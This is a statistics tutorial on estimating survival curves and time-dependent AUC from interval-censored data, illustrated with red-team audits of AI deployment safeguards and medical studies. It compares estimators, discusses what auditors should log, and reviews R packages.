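The standard way to combine such evidence is the Turnbull estimator, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the survival curve that makes the observed intervals most probable, without assuming a particular shape. Five of the twelve deployments illustrate the method: A $(0,3]$, D $(0,4]$, B $(3,6]$, J $(5,\infty)$ and L $(12,\infty)$.

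*Gone with the Record* (2022) proves that failure probability needs to go only in the Turnbull intervals. Each of these runs from a left endpoint to a right endpoint that comes immediately after it when all the endpoints are sorted. When a left and a right endpoint fall at the same age, the right one is sorted first, because $(0,3]$ includes month 3 and $(3,6]$ does not. The Turnbull intervals here are $(0,3]$, $(3,4]$, $(5,6]$ and $(12,\infty)$. Probability in $(4,5]$, which is outside them, would help explain only B's record. Moving it to $(5,6]$ keeps it inside B's interval and also puts it inside J's, so the fit can only improve.

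**Guess, then share out the deployments.** Start by giving each of the four intervals a probability of 1/4. Now divide each deployment among the Turnbull intervals that lie inside its record, in proportion to their current probabilities. In the notation of *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, the share of deployment $i$ that goes to interval $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{p_j}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{J}_i} p_r},$$

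where $\mathcal{J}_i$ is the set of Turnbull intervals inside the record of deployment $i$. A goes entirely to $(0,3]$ and L entirely to $(12,\infty)$. D splits equally between $(0,3]$ and $(3,4]$, B between $(3,4]$ and $(5,6]$, and J between $(5,6]$ and $(12,\infty)$.

The interval $(0,3]$ has received one and a half of the five deployments, so its new probability is 0.30. The four new probabilities are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. On the next pass, $(0,3]$ receives 0.6 of D instead of half, because that interval has become more probable, and the four probabilities move to 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.32. After a few more passes they settle at 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

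We can check that this is the maximum by summing, for each Turnbull interval, the reciprocals of the probabilities that the estimate gives to the records containing it. *Gone with the Record* uses a criterion of this kind, under which no total may exceed the number of deployments. For $(3,4]$, B's record has probability 1/3 and contributes 3, while D's has probability 1/2 and contributes 2. The total is 5, as it should be, and the totals for the other three intervals are also 5.

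On this curve, half of deployments survive month 5 and a third survive month 6. At 5.5 months the surviving share could be anywhere from a third to a half, because the estimator determines how much probability lies in $(5,6]$ but not where. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) calls this range the "ambiguity set" of the estimator. Testing more deployments at the same ages would not shrink it. A more elaborate version of the estimator, which *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) develops for regression, has the same ambiguity. Software often draws a straight line across each such interval, which makes the curve look more informative than it is.

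For all twelve deployments together, the estimate gives a probability of 17% to $(0,3]$, 46% to the single month $(5,6]$ and 37% to the time after month 12. The sixth month gets so much because the intervals of B, C, E, G and H all overlap there, and the estimate fits all five failures best by putting probability where they overlap. A different audit calendar would move this peak, so it need not reflect a wave of successful attacks in that month.

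The estimate also improves slowly as records accumulate. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) cites results in which it converges at about the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many deployments, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. Stronger assumptions restore the usual square-root rate. Testing every deployment at the same few ages helps because the analyst then has only a few probabilities to estimate, but it doesn't help with the ages in between.

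### What auditors have to log

Most of the coding decisions above need facts that a list of discovered jailbreaks would leave out. An adequate log would contain at least these:

| Entry | What the analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Dates of release, joining the audit programme and any withdrawal | Converting dates to ages and spotting late entry |
| The risk score and the date the developer fixed it | Showing that the score came first |
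| Each round's planned date, actual dates and the reason for any change | Setting $L$ and $R$, and telling missed rounds from clean ones |
| Configuration, harm categories and list of requests | Deciding whether a clean result covers the whole standard |
| Testers, hours, tools and level of access | Comparing the round's strength with the standard |
| The result, clean or not, and the hour at which testers met the standard | Applying the 20-hour limit, or whatever limit the plan sets |

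Clean rounds are the entries people are most likely to skip, since nothing happened. Suppose the two auditors had logged only failures. B would become $(0,6]$, E would become $(0,9]$, and F, I, J, K and L would all become $(0,\infty)$. At month 6 there would be four known failures and no known survivors. If at least one deployment had survived, AUC(6) could be anything from 0.18 to 1, even though the auditors had paid for every round that could have narrowed that range.

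The United States may soon have many more external audits. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls are working. In December the White House said the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

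None of this coverage mentions a duty to record when tests took place, how much effort went into them or which ones found nothing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no fixed deadline for finishing their work. As described, a company could keep its promise with a single assessment. One round per deployment produces only records of the form $(0,R]$ or $(L,\infty)$. These are enough to compute an ordinary AUC if every assessment takes place at the same deployment age, but they are a poor basis for anything else.

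Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and so has an interest in strict rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Desai also wants reports to explain their methods and limits and say which safeguards the assessors left out. Those demands would cover the scope entry in the table and part of the effort entry. Desai also describes a new service that includes quarterly retesting, offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Regular retests would give intervals about three months wide, if the testers keep the results that show no failures and record what they tested. The minimum standards due in January could require a log of this kind with little extra work, since the auditors will know all these facts on the day and will struggle to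 reconstruct them a year later.

### Deployments that join late

When auditors start in January 2027, many deployments will already be several months old. Late entry is not a problem by itself. If an auditor includes every deployment released in August 2026, regardless of what has happened to it since, a deployment that fails its first round at age 5 months gets the usual record, $(0,5]$.

Left truncation occurs when deployments enter the audit programme only if their safeguards have survived until then. A developer may already have withdrawn deployments whose safeguards failed, or the programme may admit only products that pass an entrance test. These early failures are missing from the audit records, which also don't show how many there were. This differs from left censoring, where the failure is recorded but its date is uncertain.

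In a hypothetical set of 200 deployments, half have a high risk score and half have a low one. By month 6, 60 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers have failed. Counting ties as half, AUC(6) is 0.71. If the audit programme admits only deployments that are still sound at month 4, it excludes 50 high scorers and 10 low scorers that have already failed. Between months 4 and 6, ten more fail in each group. An auditor who sees only the 140 admitted deployments calculates an AUC of 0.58 and concludes that the score is barely better than chance. The AUC is lower because most of the excluded failures were high scorers, which the score had ranked correctly.

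For the survival curve there is a standard repair. If a deployment joined at age $V$ because it was still sound then, its record contributes the conditional probability

$$\frac{S(L) - S(R)}{S(V)}$$

in place of $S(L) - S(R)$. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per month, a deployment has a 14% chance at release of failing in $(6,9]$, but a 21% chance once it has passed month 4. An analyst who left out the division would treat the survivors' good record as typical of all deployments.

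The AUC needs more than this, because truncation also changes the mix of scores. In the example, high scorers make up half of the releases but only 50 of the 140 entrants. Li, Acharjee and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data*. Their medical example is a score that predicts death among older patients with kidney failure. Time is measured from the start of dialysis, but patients enter the data only when they join the transplant waiting list, so anyone who died before joining is missing. They warn that widely used software, including the R package timeROC, does not account for this and may give a biased AUC.

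They prefer to weight each patient by one over the estimated probability of being in the data and uncensored. A patient with a 50% chance of lasting long enough to join would count double, other things being equal. In their simulations, one version of this weighting did best, while a regression-based alternative was biased in moderate-sized samples. The weights are right only if joining is unrelated to survival, or if recorded characteristics such as the score fully explain the connection.

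Li and colleagues also describe a weakness that would be serious in a small audit programme. If only two deployments join at release and one fails in the first month, the estimated survival curve drops by half, which halves every later value too. They address this by ignoring failures at times when very few subjects are under observation.

These estimators all require right-censored data, so an auditor can't apply them to a record like $(3,6]$. The safest course is to enrol each deployment at release and analyse late entrants separately. If every deployment was enrolled after month 4, no weighting can recover the earlier failures, because the data include no deployments that failed before then. The auditor can then report only how well the score ranks deployments that have already gone four months without a failure. That may well be the more useful number for a developer deciding which of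 its older products to retest first.

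## Estimating the curve from intervals

At month 6, four of the twelve deployments in the running example (C, E, H and J) have undefined status, so AUC(6) could be anything from 0.69 to 0.97. The main ways to get a single number are to leave those four out, guess when they failed, count each as partly failed and partly sound, or fit one model to all the scores and intervals together.

Twelve deployments are too few to show whether a method's estimates tend to be too high or too low, so our second example is a very large invented study in which we know the truth. Half of the deployments have a high score and a constant hazard of 0.2 per month, and the other half have a low score and a constant hazard of 0.05 per month. Testers hold rounds at months 4 and 8. If we knew every failure date, AUC(6) would be 0.72, counting tied scores as half.

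### Leaving out the undefined deployments

The simplest method, from Li and Ma's *Time-dependent ROC analysis under diverse censoring patterns* (2011), is to discard every subject whose interval contains the horizon and compute an ordinary AUC from the rest. In the running example this leaves A, B, D and G as failures and F, I, K and L as survivors. The failed deployment has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, all except G against F, so the AUC is 0.94.

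In the large study, the same method gives 0.76 instead of 0.72. It discards the deployments that failed between months 4 and 8, which are the hardest to sort into early and late failures. Its "month 6" estimate therefore compares deployments that failed by month 4 with those that lasted past month 8. Almost any useful score will separate these two groups more easily than it separates all deployments at month 6.

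More deployments would not help, because the estimate converges to 0.76 as the study grows. More rounds would help, as would rounds closer to the horizon. In *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models with interval-censored data*, Wu and Cook (2020) make the same objection in general terms, that the subjects whose status can be established are a biased sample of all subjects. They correct for this by weighting the known subjects, which requires a model of when inspections happen.

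Leaving deployments out does not bias the estimate when the reason is unrelated to failure. For example, if the auditor never tested some deployments because a contractor went bankrupt, the rest are still representative.

### Giving each failure a date

The analyst can also replace each interval with a single date and use software for right-censored data. With midpoints, C and H fail at month 6 and E fails at month 7. J has no observed failure and no clean round after month 5, so the simplest right-censored method drops it. This leaves six failures and five survivors. Of the 30 pairs, 26 are in the right order, which gives 0.87.

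That result depends on a coincidence. The midpoints for C and H, two of the twelve deployments, fall exactly on the month 6 horizon, and the definition counts a failure at that point as a failure by month 6. If the calendar auditor had held every round one day later, both would have counted as survivors and the AUC would have been 0.86.

If the date of discovery is taken as the date of failure, C and H fail at month 8 and E at month 9, so all three count as survivors at month 6. J drops out again. Of the 28 pairs, 24 are in the right order, so the AUC is also 0.86.

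All three figures are close to those from the better methods below, but only by luck. In the large study, midpoints give 0.74 and discovery dates give 0.70, while the true value is 0.72. The midpoint method treats every deployment that failed between months 4 and 8 as having failed by month 6. The discovery method treats all of these deployments as having survived past month 6, so its survivors include many high-scoring deployments that had already failed. Neither error shrinks as the study grows, and with a different schedule of red-team rounds either could be larger or have the opposite sign.

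Discovery dates can be used without correction only when the developer wants to know whether the score predicts what auditors will have found by a given time, such as month 6. Discovery is then the event of interest, but the answer depends on the audit calendar as much as on the safeguards.

*Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the appearance of distant metastases predicts death in patients with soft tissue sarcoma. X-rays at scheduled visits reveal the metastases, so their exact onset dates are unknown. The researchers conclude that analysts should allow for this uncertainty when they compute the AUC as well as when they fit the model. Their numbers don't carry over to audits, because in their problem the predictor has the uncertain date and the date of death is exact.

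### Counting a deployment partly as failed

Díaz-Coto and colleagues keep every deployment and split the undefined ones. Each deployment $i$ gets a weight $p_i(t)$, the probability that it had failed by the horizon given its interval and its score:

$$p_i(t) = P(T_i \le t \mid L_i < T_i \le R_i,\ x_i) = \frac{S(L_i \mid x_i) - S(t \mid x_i)}{S(L_i \mid x_i) - S(R_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Here $S(t \mid x)$ is the survival function for deployments with score $x$. The numerator is the probability of failing in the part of the interval before $t$, and the denominator is the probability of failing anywhere in the interval. Known failures have weight 1 and known survivors have weight 0. They call this the mixed-subjects approach because an undefined deployment counts as $p_i$ of a failure and $1 - p_i$ of a survivor.

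For example, if failures are equally likely throughout an interval, C and H, with intervals of $(4,8]$, each have a weight of 0.5 at month 6, and E, with $(5,9]$, has a weight of 0.25. J was sound at month 5 and its interval has no upper limit, so its weight depends on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.1 per month, J has about a 10% chance of failing by month 6.

The weights add up to 5.35 failures and 6.65 survivors. A threshold of 0.65 flags A, B, C, D and E, which together account for 3.75 failures, so the sensitivity is 3.75/5.35, or 0.70. Those below the threshold account for 5.4 survivors, so the specificity is 5.4/6.65, or 0.81. Repeating this for every threshold gives the whole curve.

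The area under it is a weighted count of pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j p_i\,(1-p_j)\left[\mathbf{1}(x_i > x_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(x_i = x_j)\right]}{\sum_i p_i \, \sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

For example, the pair with C as the failure and E as the survivor counts as $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ of a pair. The sum also includes C paired with itself, which counts as a tie, because C is half in each group. The pair weights total 35.6, of which 30.8 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.87.

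In simulations, Díaz-Coto and colleagues compared their mixed-subjects estimator with dropping the subjects whose status was undefined. In one set, the score and the failure time were strongly related, but not in the way their method assumes. They set the horizon at the time by which a quarter of the subjects had failed, and 27% had undefined status at that point. The true AUC was 0.854. With 250 subjects, the mixed-subjects estimates averaged 0.846 and the estimates from dropping averaged 0.899. Doubling the sample to 500 did not reduce the error from dropping, which then averaged 0.901. With a much weaker score, whose true AUC was 0.654, the mixed-subjects estimates averaged 0.650 at 500 subjects and the estimates from dropping averaged 0.686.

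Conditions in these simulations are more favorable than in most audits. Díaz-Coto and colleagues left 35% of the intervals open on the right, but none of the others was longer than half the median time to failure, and the inspection times met the non-informative condition by construction. In their hepatitis C data, which are less precise, the check-up that found severe liver scarring often came decades after diagnosis, and the intervals with a known right end averaged about 20 years.

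| Horizon (years) | Worsened | Not worsened | Undefined | AUC, mixed subjects | AUC, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 188 | 290 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 41 | 148 | 299 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 90 | 107 | 291 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 148 | 71 | 269 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

At five years, dropping discards 290 of 488 patients and estimates sensitivity from the ten whose doctors found severe scarring within five years of diagnosis. An AUC of 0.93 would place a score among the best in medicine, whereas a score with an AUC of 0.65 is modestly useful. Nobody knows the true AUC for these patients, so we cannot tell from the table whether 0.65 is right, but the simulations make it likely that 0.93 is far too high. An auditor whose table of intervals looks like the first row should expect problems with any method.

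### Which survival curve to use

The weights require a survival curve, and the choice of curve matters a good deal when there are few deployments. The Turnbull estimate for the twelve deployments peaks in $(5,6]$ and puts no failures elsewhere in the intervals of C, E and H. With weights from that curve, all three count as certain failures by month 6, J gets a weight of 0.56, and the AUC rises to 0.90. If we move the horizon back to month 5, the weights for C and H fall from 1 to 0.

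This would also happen with the version Díaz-Coto and colleagues use. They fit a proportional hazards model, in which the score multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age, and let the underlying curve take any shape. That curve still changes only within Turnbull intervals. Only one of these, $(5,6]$, lies inside $(4,8]$, so C and H would get a weight of 1 whatever their scores were. In a study with hundreds of deployments and many different round ages, the Turnbull intervals are short and numerous, so the problem shrinks.

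Assuming a smooth curve is safer in a small study. The simplest such curve has a constant hazard. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that hazard from the twelve intervals is 0.096 per month, which gives weights of 0.55 for C and H, 0.29 for E and 0.09 for J. The AUC is 0.87, the same as with the illustrative weights.

A Weibull curve is a little more flexible, since its hazard can rise or fall steadily with age. Neither shape allows for a sudden burst of failures after somebody publishes a new attack, so an analyst who knows of such a burst should not expect to see it in a smooth curve. The assumption of smoothness is at least explicit, whereas a reader could mistake the peak in the Turnbull curve for a finding.

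In *Time-dependent ROC curve estimation for interval-censored data*, Beyene and El Ghouch (2022) also estimate the status of each undefined subject from the probability of survival given the score, but the analyst can obtain that probability from a parametric model such as the Weibull or from a method that assumes no particular shape. The analyst can also smooth the ROC curve, which otherwise rises in steps. In their simulations, their estimators performed better overall than a competing method. They also applied the method to data on decompression sickness and oral health, where examiners likewise detect events only some time after they occur.

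### Weights that depend on the score

The formula for $p_i(t)$ includes the score, which makes the evaluation circular. We want to know whether high-scoring deployments fail early. If the weights already assume that they do, a deployment whose status at $t$ is undefined counts mostly as a failure when its score is high and mostly as a survivor when its score is low, which raises the AUC.

The alternative is to calculate the weights from a survival curve that ignores the score. The method for right-censored data that Díaz-Coto and colleagues extended came in both versions, with and without the score. But leaving the score out has a drawback too, because it pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Two undefined deployments with the same interval get the same weight even if one has the highest score in the study and the other has the lowest, so within that group the score ranks no better than chance.

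The earlier example of 200 deployments shows how large both effects can be. By month 6, 60 of the 100 high scorers and 20 of the 100 low scorers had failed, and AUC(6) was 0.71. If the auditor never tests a randomly chosen half of each group, the records for those deployments are $(0,\infty)$. Overall, 40% of deployments fail by month 6, so a curve that ignores the score gives each untested deployment a weight of 0.4, and the estimated AUC is 0.60. Weights that use the score correctly, 0.6 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, give an AUC of 0.71.

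Suppose instead that the score is worthless, so that 40 deployments fail in each group and the true AUC is 0.5. A developer who is confident in the score still supplies weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for the untested half. The estimated AUC is again 0.60, although the tested deployments contain no evidence that the score works. An auditor who sees only the 0.60 can't tell whether the score is useful and the developer chose cautious weights, or the score is useless and the developer chose optimistic ones.

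Leaving out the untested deployments would have given the right answer in both cases, because the auditor chose them at random. The analyst should therefore leave records of $(0,\infty)$ out of the weighted AUC. Deployments like C need the weights, because whether their intervals straddle the horizon depends on when they failed.

Estimating the weights from the audit records is less risky than accepting them from the developer. If the score is worthless and the sample is large, the fitted model will show no relationship, and the weights will hardly vary with the score. In a small sample, the model will fit some chance relationship and apply it to every undefined deployment.

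In *Time-dependent Predictive Accuracy Metrics in the Context of Interval Censoring*, Yang, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of estimating a prediction model's AUC. They used simulations based on men with prostate cancer, whose doctors look for progression by biopsy at intervals of a year or more. One method took its weights from the same model whose accuracy was being tested. The other used only men whose status was certain, reweighted to represent the rest. The first method tended to overestimate the AUC, so they describe it as "overly optimistic".

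The problem appeared even though each model was tested on a fresh data set, so splitting the data does not fix it. A model that wrongly treats high scorers as certain to fail will make the same error in the second half of the data.

Yet the typical error of the optimistic method was often no worse, because its estimates varied less from one simulated study to the next:

| Simulated setting | Typical error, model's own weights | Typical error, known cases only |
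|---|---|---|
| Correct model, usual biopsy schedule | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Model without an important predictor | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| Correct model, biopsies 0.3 to 1 year apart | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Correct model, biopsies 0.3 to 4 years apart | 0.060 | 0.117 |

The last row matters most for audits. When inspections are rare and irregular, few subjects' status is known for certain, and using only those subjects nearly doubled the error. However, each simulated data set had 300 men, and Yang and colleagues had the correct model because they had used it to generate the data, while an auditor has no such model for safeguards.

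Wu and Cook warn more strongly that filling in unknown outcomes from a model can cause serious bias if the model is wrong. The hepatitis C example depends on a model at two steps. Díaz-Coto and colleagues built the score from age and a genetic variant, weighting them by fitting a proportional hazards model to the same patients, and then used a model of the same kind to split the patients whose outcomes were undefined. Even the AUC of 0.65 may therefore overstate how well the score predicts.

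In the running example, the two kinds of weight differ little. If we let the constant hazard depend on the score, the fitted hazard is multiplied by about 1.7 for every 0.1 increase in score. C has a high score, so it probably failed earlier in its interval than we thought, and its weight rises from 0.55 to 0.64. J has a low score, and its weight falls from 0.09 to 0.02. The AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.89.

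| Method | C | E | H | J | AUC(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | out | out | out | out | 0.94 |
| Midpoint | 1 | 0 | 1 | out | 0.87 |
| Discovery date | 0 | 0 | 0 | out | 0.86 |
| Illustrative weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant hazard, score ignored | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Constant hazard, score used | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Turnbull curve, score ignored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

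The intervals limit how much the model can distort the estimate. C failed between months 4 and 8 whatever its score, so the model affects only where in those four months the failure is placed. J's interval has no upper limit, so its weight changed by a factor of four, although the weight was too small to matter. The score therefore has the most influence on the weights when intervals are long or when many deployments left the audit programme before the horizon.

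An auditor should report the AUC both with and without the score in the weights. If it is 0.71 with the score and 0.60 without it, readers need to know that the difference depends on the model. The version without the score should come first because it is harder to inflate. It is not a guaranteed lower limit, though, because a badly chosen survival curve can still inflate it, as the last row of the table shows.

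### Modelling scores and failure times together

Wu and colleagues avoid splitting individual deployments. They estimate the joint distribution of failure time and score,

$$F(t,c) = P(T \le t,\ X \le c),$$

together with the distribution of the score alone, $G(c) = P(X \le c)$. These two functions determine the whole ROC curve at any horizon:

$$\text{sensitivity}(c,t) = \frac{F(t,\infty) - F(t,c)}{F(t,\infty)},$$

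$$1 - \text{specificity}(c,t) = \frac{1 - G(c) - F(t,\infty) + F(t,c)}{1 - F(t,\infty)}.$$

In the example of 200 deployments, 40% fail by month 6, 50% have a low score, and 10% have a low score and fail by month 6. With the threshold set between the low and high scores, the sensitivity is $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75$, since 60 of the 80 failures have high scores. The false-alarm rate is $(1 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.1)/0.6 = 0.33$, since 40 of the 120 survivors have high scores.

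The records do not give $F$ directly, so Wu and colleagues look for the $F$ and $G$ that make the records most probable. A deployment with score $x$ and interval $(L,R]$ contributes

$$\frac{\partial F(R,x)}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial F(L,x)}{\partial x},$$

which is the probability density of having that score and failing in that interval. If the first round found the failure, $L$ is 0 and the second term disappears. If no round has found a failure, the contribution is $G'(x) - \partial F(L,x)/\partial x$, the density of having that score and lasting beyond $L$. Multiplying the contributions of all the deployments gives the likelihood.

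Searching through every possible $F$ is impractical, so the method restricts $F$ to surfaces built from splines, which are smooth polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Constraints on the coefficients ensure that no combination of score and failure time gets a negative probability. The number of knots grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a larger study can support a more detailed surface. Statisticians call this approach a sieve. The analyst then puts the best-fitting surface into the formulas above and computes the area.

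This method makes no assumption about how the score affects the hazard, so its treatment of undefined deployments doesn't depend on such an assumption. However, it requires many coefficients. With the settings Wu and colleagues used in their simulations, and as many knots for the score as for time, it would have to estimate 56 coefficients from 100 deployments. It would have to estimate 20 from the twelve deployments in the running example, so there is no point in running it on them.

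Wu and colleagues modelled their simulations on a lung cancer trial with an inspection every six weeks. They calculated 95% confidence intervals by the bootstrap, recalculating the AUC on many samples drawn with replacement from the original subjects. In a setting with a weak score, a 12-week horizon and 30% of subjects right-censored, the true AUC was 0.68, and the intervals contained it 84.5% of the time with 100 subjects and 96.1% of the time with 300. Across all eight settings, this coverage ranged from 81.6% to 96.0% with 100 subjects and from 93.0% to 96.8% with 300.

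An interval that should miss the true value one time in twenty but misses it nearly one time in six would badly mislead an auditor. The estimates also tended to be slightly low, more so when the score was strong. With a true AUC of 0.95 and 100 subjects, they averaged about 0.91. Wu and colleagues think this happened because they placed the knots for time and score separately, ignoring how the two are related.

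The proof that the estimate converges to the truth covers only horizons at which an inspection could take place. In the running example, testers held rounds at ages 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months, so the proof would cover month 6 but not month 7. The software will still produce an AUC(7) by interpolating along the smooth surface between months 6 and 8.

### Software

All of these methods have R packages, so an auditor can run them without programming the likelihood. The packages differ in their assumptions and in how well they are maintained.

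The package intcensROC fits the spline model of Wu and colleagues. For each subject, it takes two inspection times, the score and a code, according to its manual, *AUC Estimation of Interval Censored Survival Data* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The code is 1 for a failure before the first time, 2 for a failure between the two and 3 for a failure after the second. Deployment L, which had not failed by month 12, therefore needs 12 as its second time and a code of 3, not 12 as its first time and infinity as its second.

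The *intcensROC* package (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) has no built-in confidence intervals, so the user has to write a bootstrap to get them. Its latest listed version dates from June 2021, and a copy of its page on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, carried a notice that problems needed fixing before 18 December 2025. Users would be wise to check that it still installs before writing it into an audit plan.

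The package cenROC implements the method of Beyene and El Ghouch. Its manual, *Estimating Time-Dependent ROC Curve and AUC for Censored Data*, uses the same notation as the running example. The analyst enters $L = 0$ for a failure at the first round and an infinite $R$ for a deployment with no failure yet. The output includes each deployment's weight, so an auditor can see how the software treated every undefined deployment and publish the weights next to the AUC.

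Its help text names the nonparametric option as the default but, in the same sentence, describes it as parametric with a Weibull distribution. The source code, *Time-dependent ROC curve estimation for interval-censored survival data*, shows that the function fits a Weibull model unless the user chooses otherwise. Someone who assumes the default is nonparametric will report a Weibull-based estimate as assumption-free, so an audit plan should set the option explicitly. By default, the function also draws no bootstrap samples and so gives no confidence interval.

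cenROC bases its weights on survival given the score, so an auditor has to calculate the version that uses the intervals alone separately. This takes a few lines of code to fit a survival curve to the intervals, calculate $p_i(t)$ from the formula, and count the weighted pairs.

A third package, icsurvROC, offers nonparametric and semiparametric estimates through one main function. RDocumentation's *Interval Censored Survival ROC* (2018) lists only one version, 0.1.0, from December 2018, and two downloads a month. With so few users, errors could go unnoticed for years, so the package is better as a cross-check than as the main tool.

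The R function that Díaz-Coto and colleagues print in an appendix needs some care. It requires a missing value, not infinity, for the right end of a right-censored interval. The code comments swap the labels for failures and survivors, but the arithmetic handles the two groups correctly. The function also computes the area by adding 51 rectangles of width 0.02, one more than fits between 0 and 1, so a worthless score gets an AUC of 0.51 instead of 0.5. This small error always makes the score look better. Users can recompute the area from the curve's points, which the function also returns.

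### Choosing an estimator

The auditor should choose the estimator before seeing any results, along with the horizon and the definition of failure. The number of deployments and the audit calendar are enough to decide:

1. If every deployment has a round at the horizon, count pairs. No other method will improve on that.
2. Otherwise, publish the number of undefined deployments and the lowest and highest possible AUC. If the whole range supports the same decision, stop there.
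3. With fewer than about 300 deployments, use the mixed-subjects estimator with a constant-hazard or Weibull curve. Report it first with weights that ignore the score and then with weights that use it.
4. With 300 or more, and a horizon at which rounds take place, use the spline model of Wu and colleagues as the main estimate and the two weighted estimates as checks.

The figure of 300 comes from one set of simulations and is a rough guide. Dropping undefined deployments, or using midpoints or discovery dates as failure times, is useful only for comparison with older work. If the two weighted estimates would lead to different decisions, the existing records can't show which is right, and the money for further analysis would be better spent on a red-team round at the horizon for the next group of deployments.

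## Rounds timed by the score or by suspicion

Every estimator so far assumes that the timing of rounds has nothing to do with the failures they are meant to find. Wu and colleagues state this as a condition on the two observation times, $U$ and $V$, that their method uses for each subject. With $X$ for the score, it is

$$(U,V) \perp (T,X),$$

where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. The condition applies to the schedule as a whole. The endpoints $L$ and $R$ of a record always depend on $T$, because they are the rounds on either side of it.

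A weaker condition is enough for estimating failure times. Cook and Lawless (2021), in *Independence conditions and the analysis of life history studies with intermittent observation*, call a series of visits conditionally independent if

$$P(\text{visit at } t \mid \text{full history}) = P(\text{visit at } t \mid \text{observed history}).$$

An auditor may use the score and the results of earlier rounds to decide when to test next. The decision must not depend on anything that has happened to the safeguards since the last round, because that could include a failure nobody has noticed yet.

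### Testing high scorers more often

An auditor with a limited budget will want to test the riskiest-looking deployments most often. Suppose the score has two levels, high and low, with 100 deployments at each, but is useless because every deployment has the same hazard of 0.1 per month. Testers hold rounds at months 2, 4 and 6 for the high scorers but only at month 6 for the low scorers. The horizon is month 5.

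| Record | High scorers | Low scorers | Status at month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2] | 18 | – | failed |
| (2, 4] | 15 | – | failed |
| (4, 6] | 12 | – | undefined |
| (0, 6] | – | 45 | undefined |
| (6, ∞) | 55 | 55 | not failed |

If the analyst drops the undefined deployments, all 33 known failures are high scorers, because no low scorer had a round early enough to reveal a failure by month 5. Half of the 110 known survivors are also high scorers. Each failure outranks the low-scoring survivors and ties with the high-scoring ones, so the AUC is 0.75 when the true value is 0.5.

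This error doesn't depend on the hazard, and a larger study would not reduce it. The error grows when high scores are rare. If only one deployment in ten had a high score, the same schedule would give an AUC of 0.95. Using discovery dates is no better, and gives an AUC of 0.80 in the original example.

We can repair this because the auditor chose the schedule by looking only at the score, which is in the records. For a deployment with score $x$, the probability of having consecutive rounds at ages $l$ and $r$ and failing between them is

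$$P(\text{rounds at } l, r \mid x) \times \bigl[S(l \mid x) - S(r \mid x)\bigr].$$

The first factor describes the auditor's habits and contains no information about when safeguards fail, so it doesn't affect which survival curve best fits the records. The rest is the ordinary interval-censored likelihood for deployments with that score. In the example, the correct curve gives each high scorer with the record $(4,6]$ a weight of 0.53 and each low scorer with $(0,6]$ a weight of 0.87. Both groups then have about 39 failures by month 5, and the AUC is 0.50.

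The same argument applies to Wu and colleagues' spline model. They assumed full independence, but their likelihood is still correct when the schedule depends only on the score.

When the score has set the schedule of rounds, a report should put the estimate with score-dependent weights first. The estimate with weights that ignore the score is normally the safer main one, but here those weights rest on a survival curve that mixes two groups with different schedules. In the earlier large study, high scorers had a hazard of 0.2 per month, low scorers had 0.05, and AUC(6) was 0.72. If high scorers have a single round at month 3 and low scorers a single round at month 6, a constant-hazard curve that ignores the score gives an AUC(6) estimate of 0.67, while separate constant-hazard curves for the two groups give 0.72.

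Medical researchers have measured the effect of ignoring this kind of dependence. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* (Hsu, Long and Alberts, 2009) studies a trial of a drug meant to stop bowel polyps from coming back. Patients were due to have one colonoscopy near the end of three years, but about 40% had one early. The reasons for an early examination, such as a history of polyps, may also make recurrence more likely.

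In simulations by Hsu and colleagues, patients at higher risk tended to have their only examination early. The true three-year recurrence rate was 49.5%. When half of the patients had early examinations, the standard interval-censored estimate averaged 40.7%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 47% of the time. Hsu and colleagues grouped patients by recorded risk factors, estimated recurrence within each group and averaged the results. This raised the average estimate to 46.8% and the coverage of the intervals to 89%. The remaining error came partly from sorting a continuous risk into a few groups.

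In the real trial, the standard estimate of the odds ratio for recurrence was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.14), which is inconclusive. The adjusted estimate was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.98), which favours the drug.

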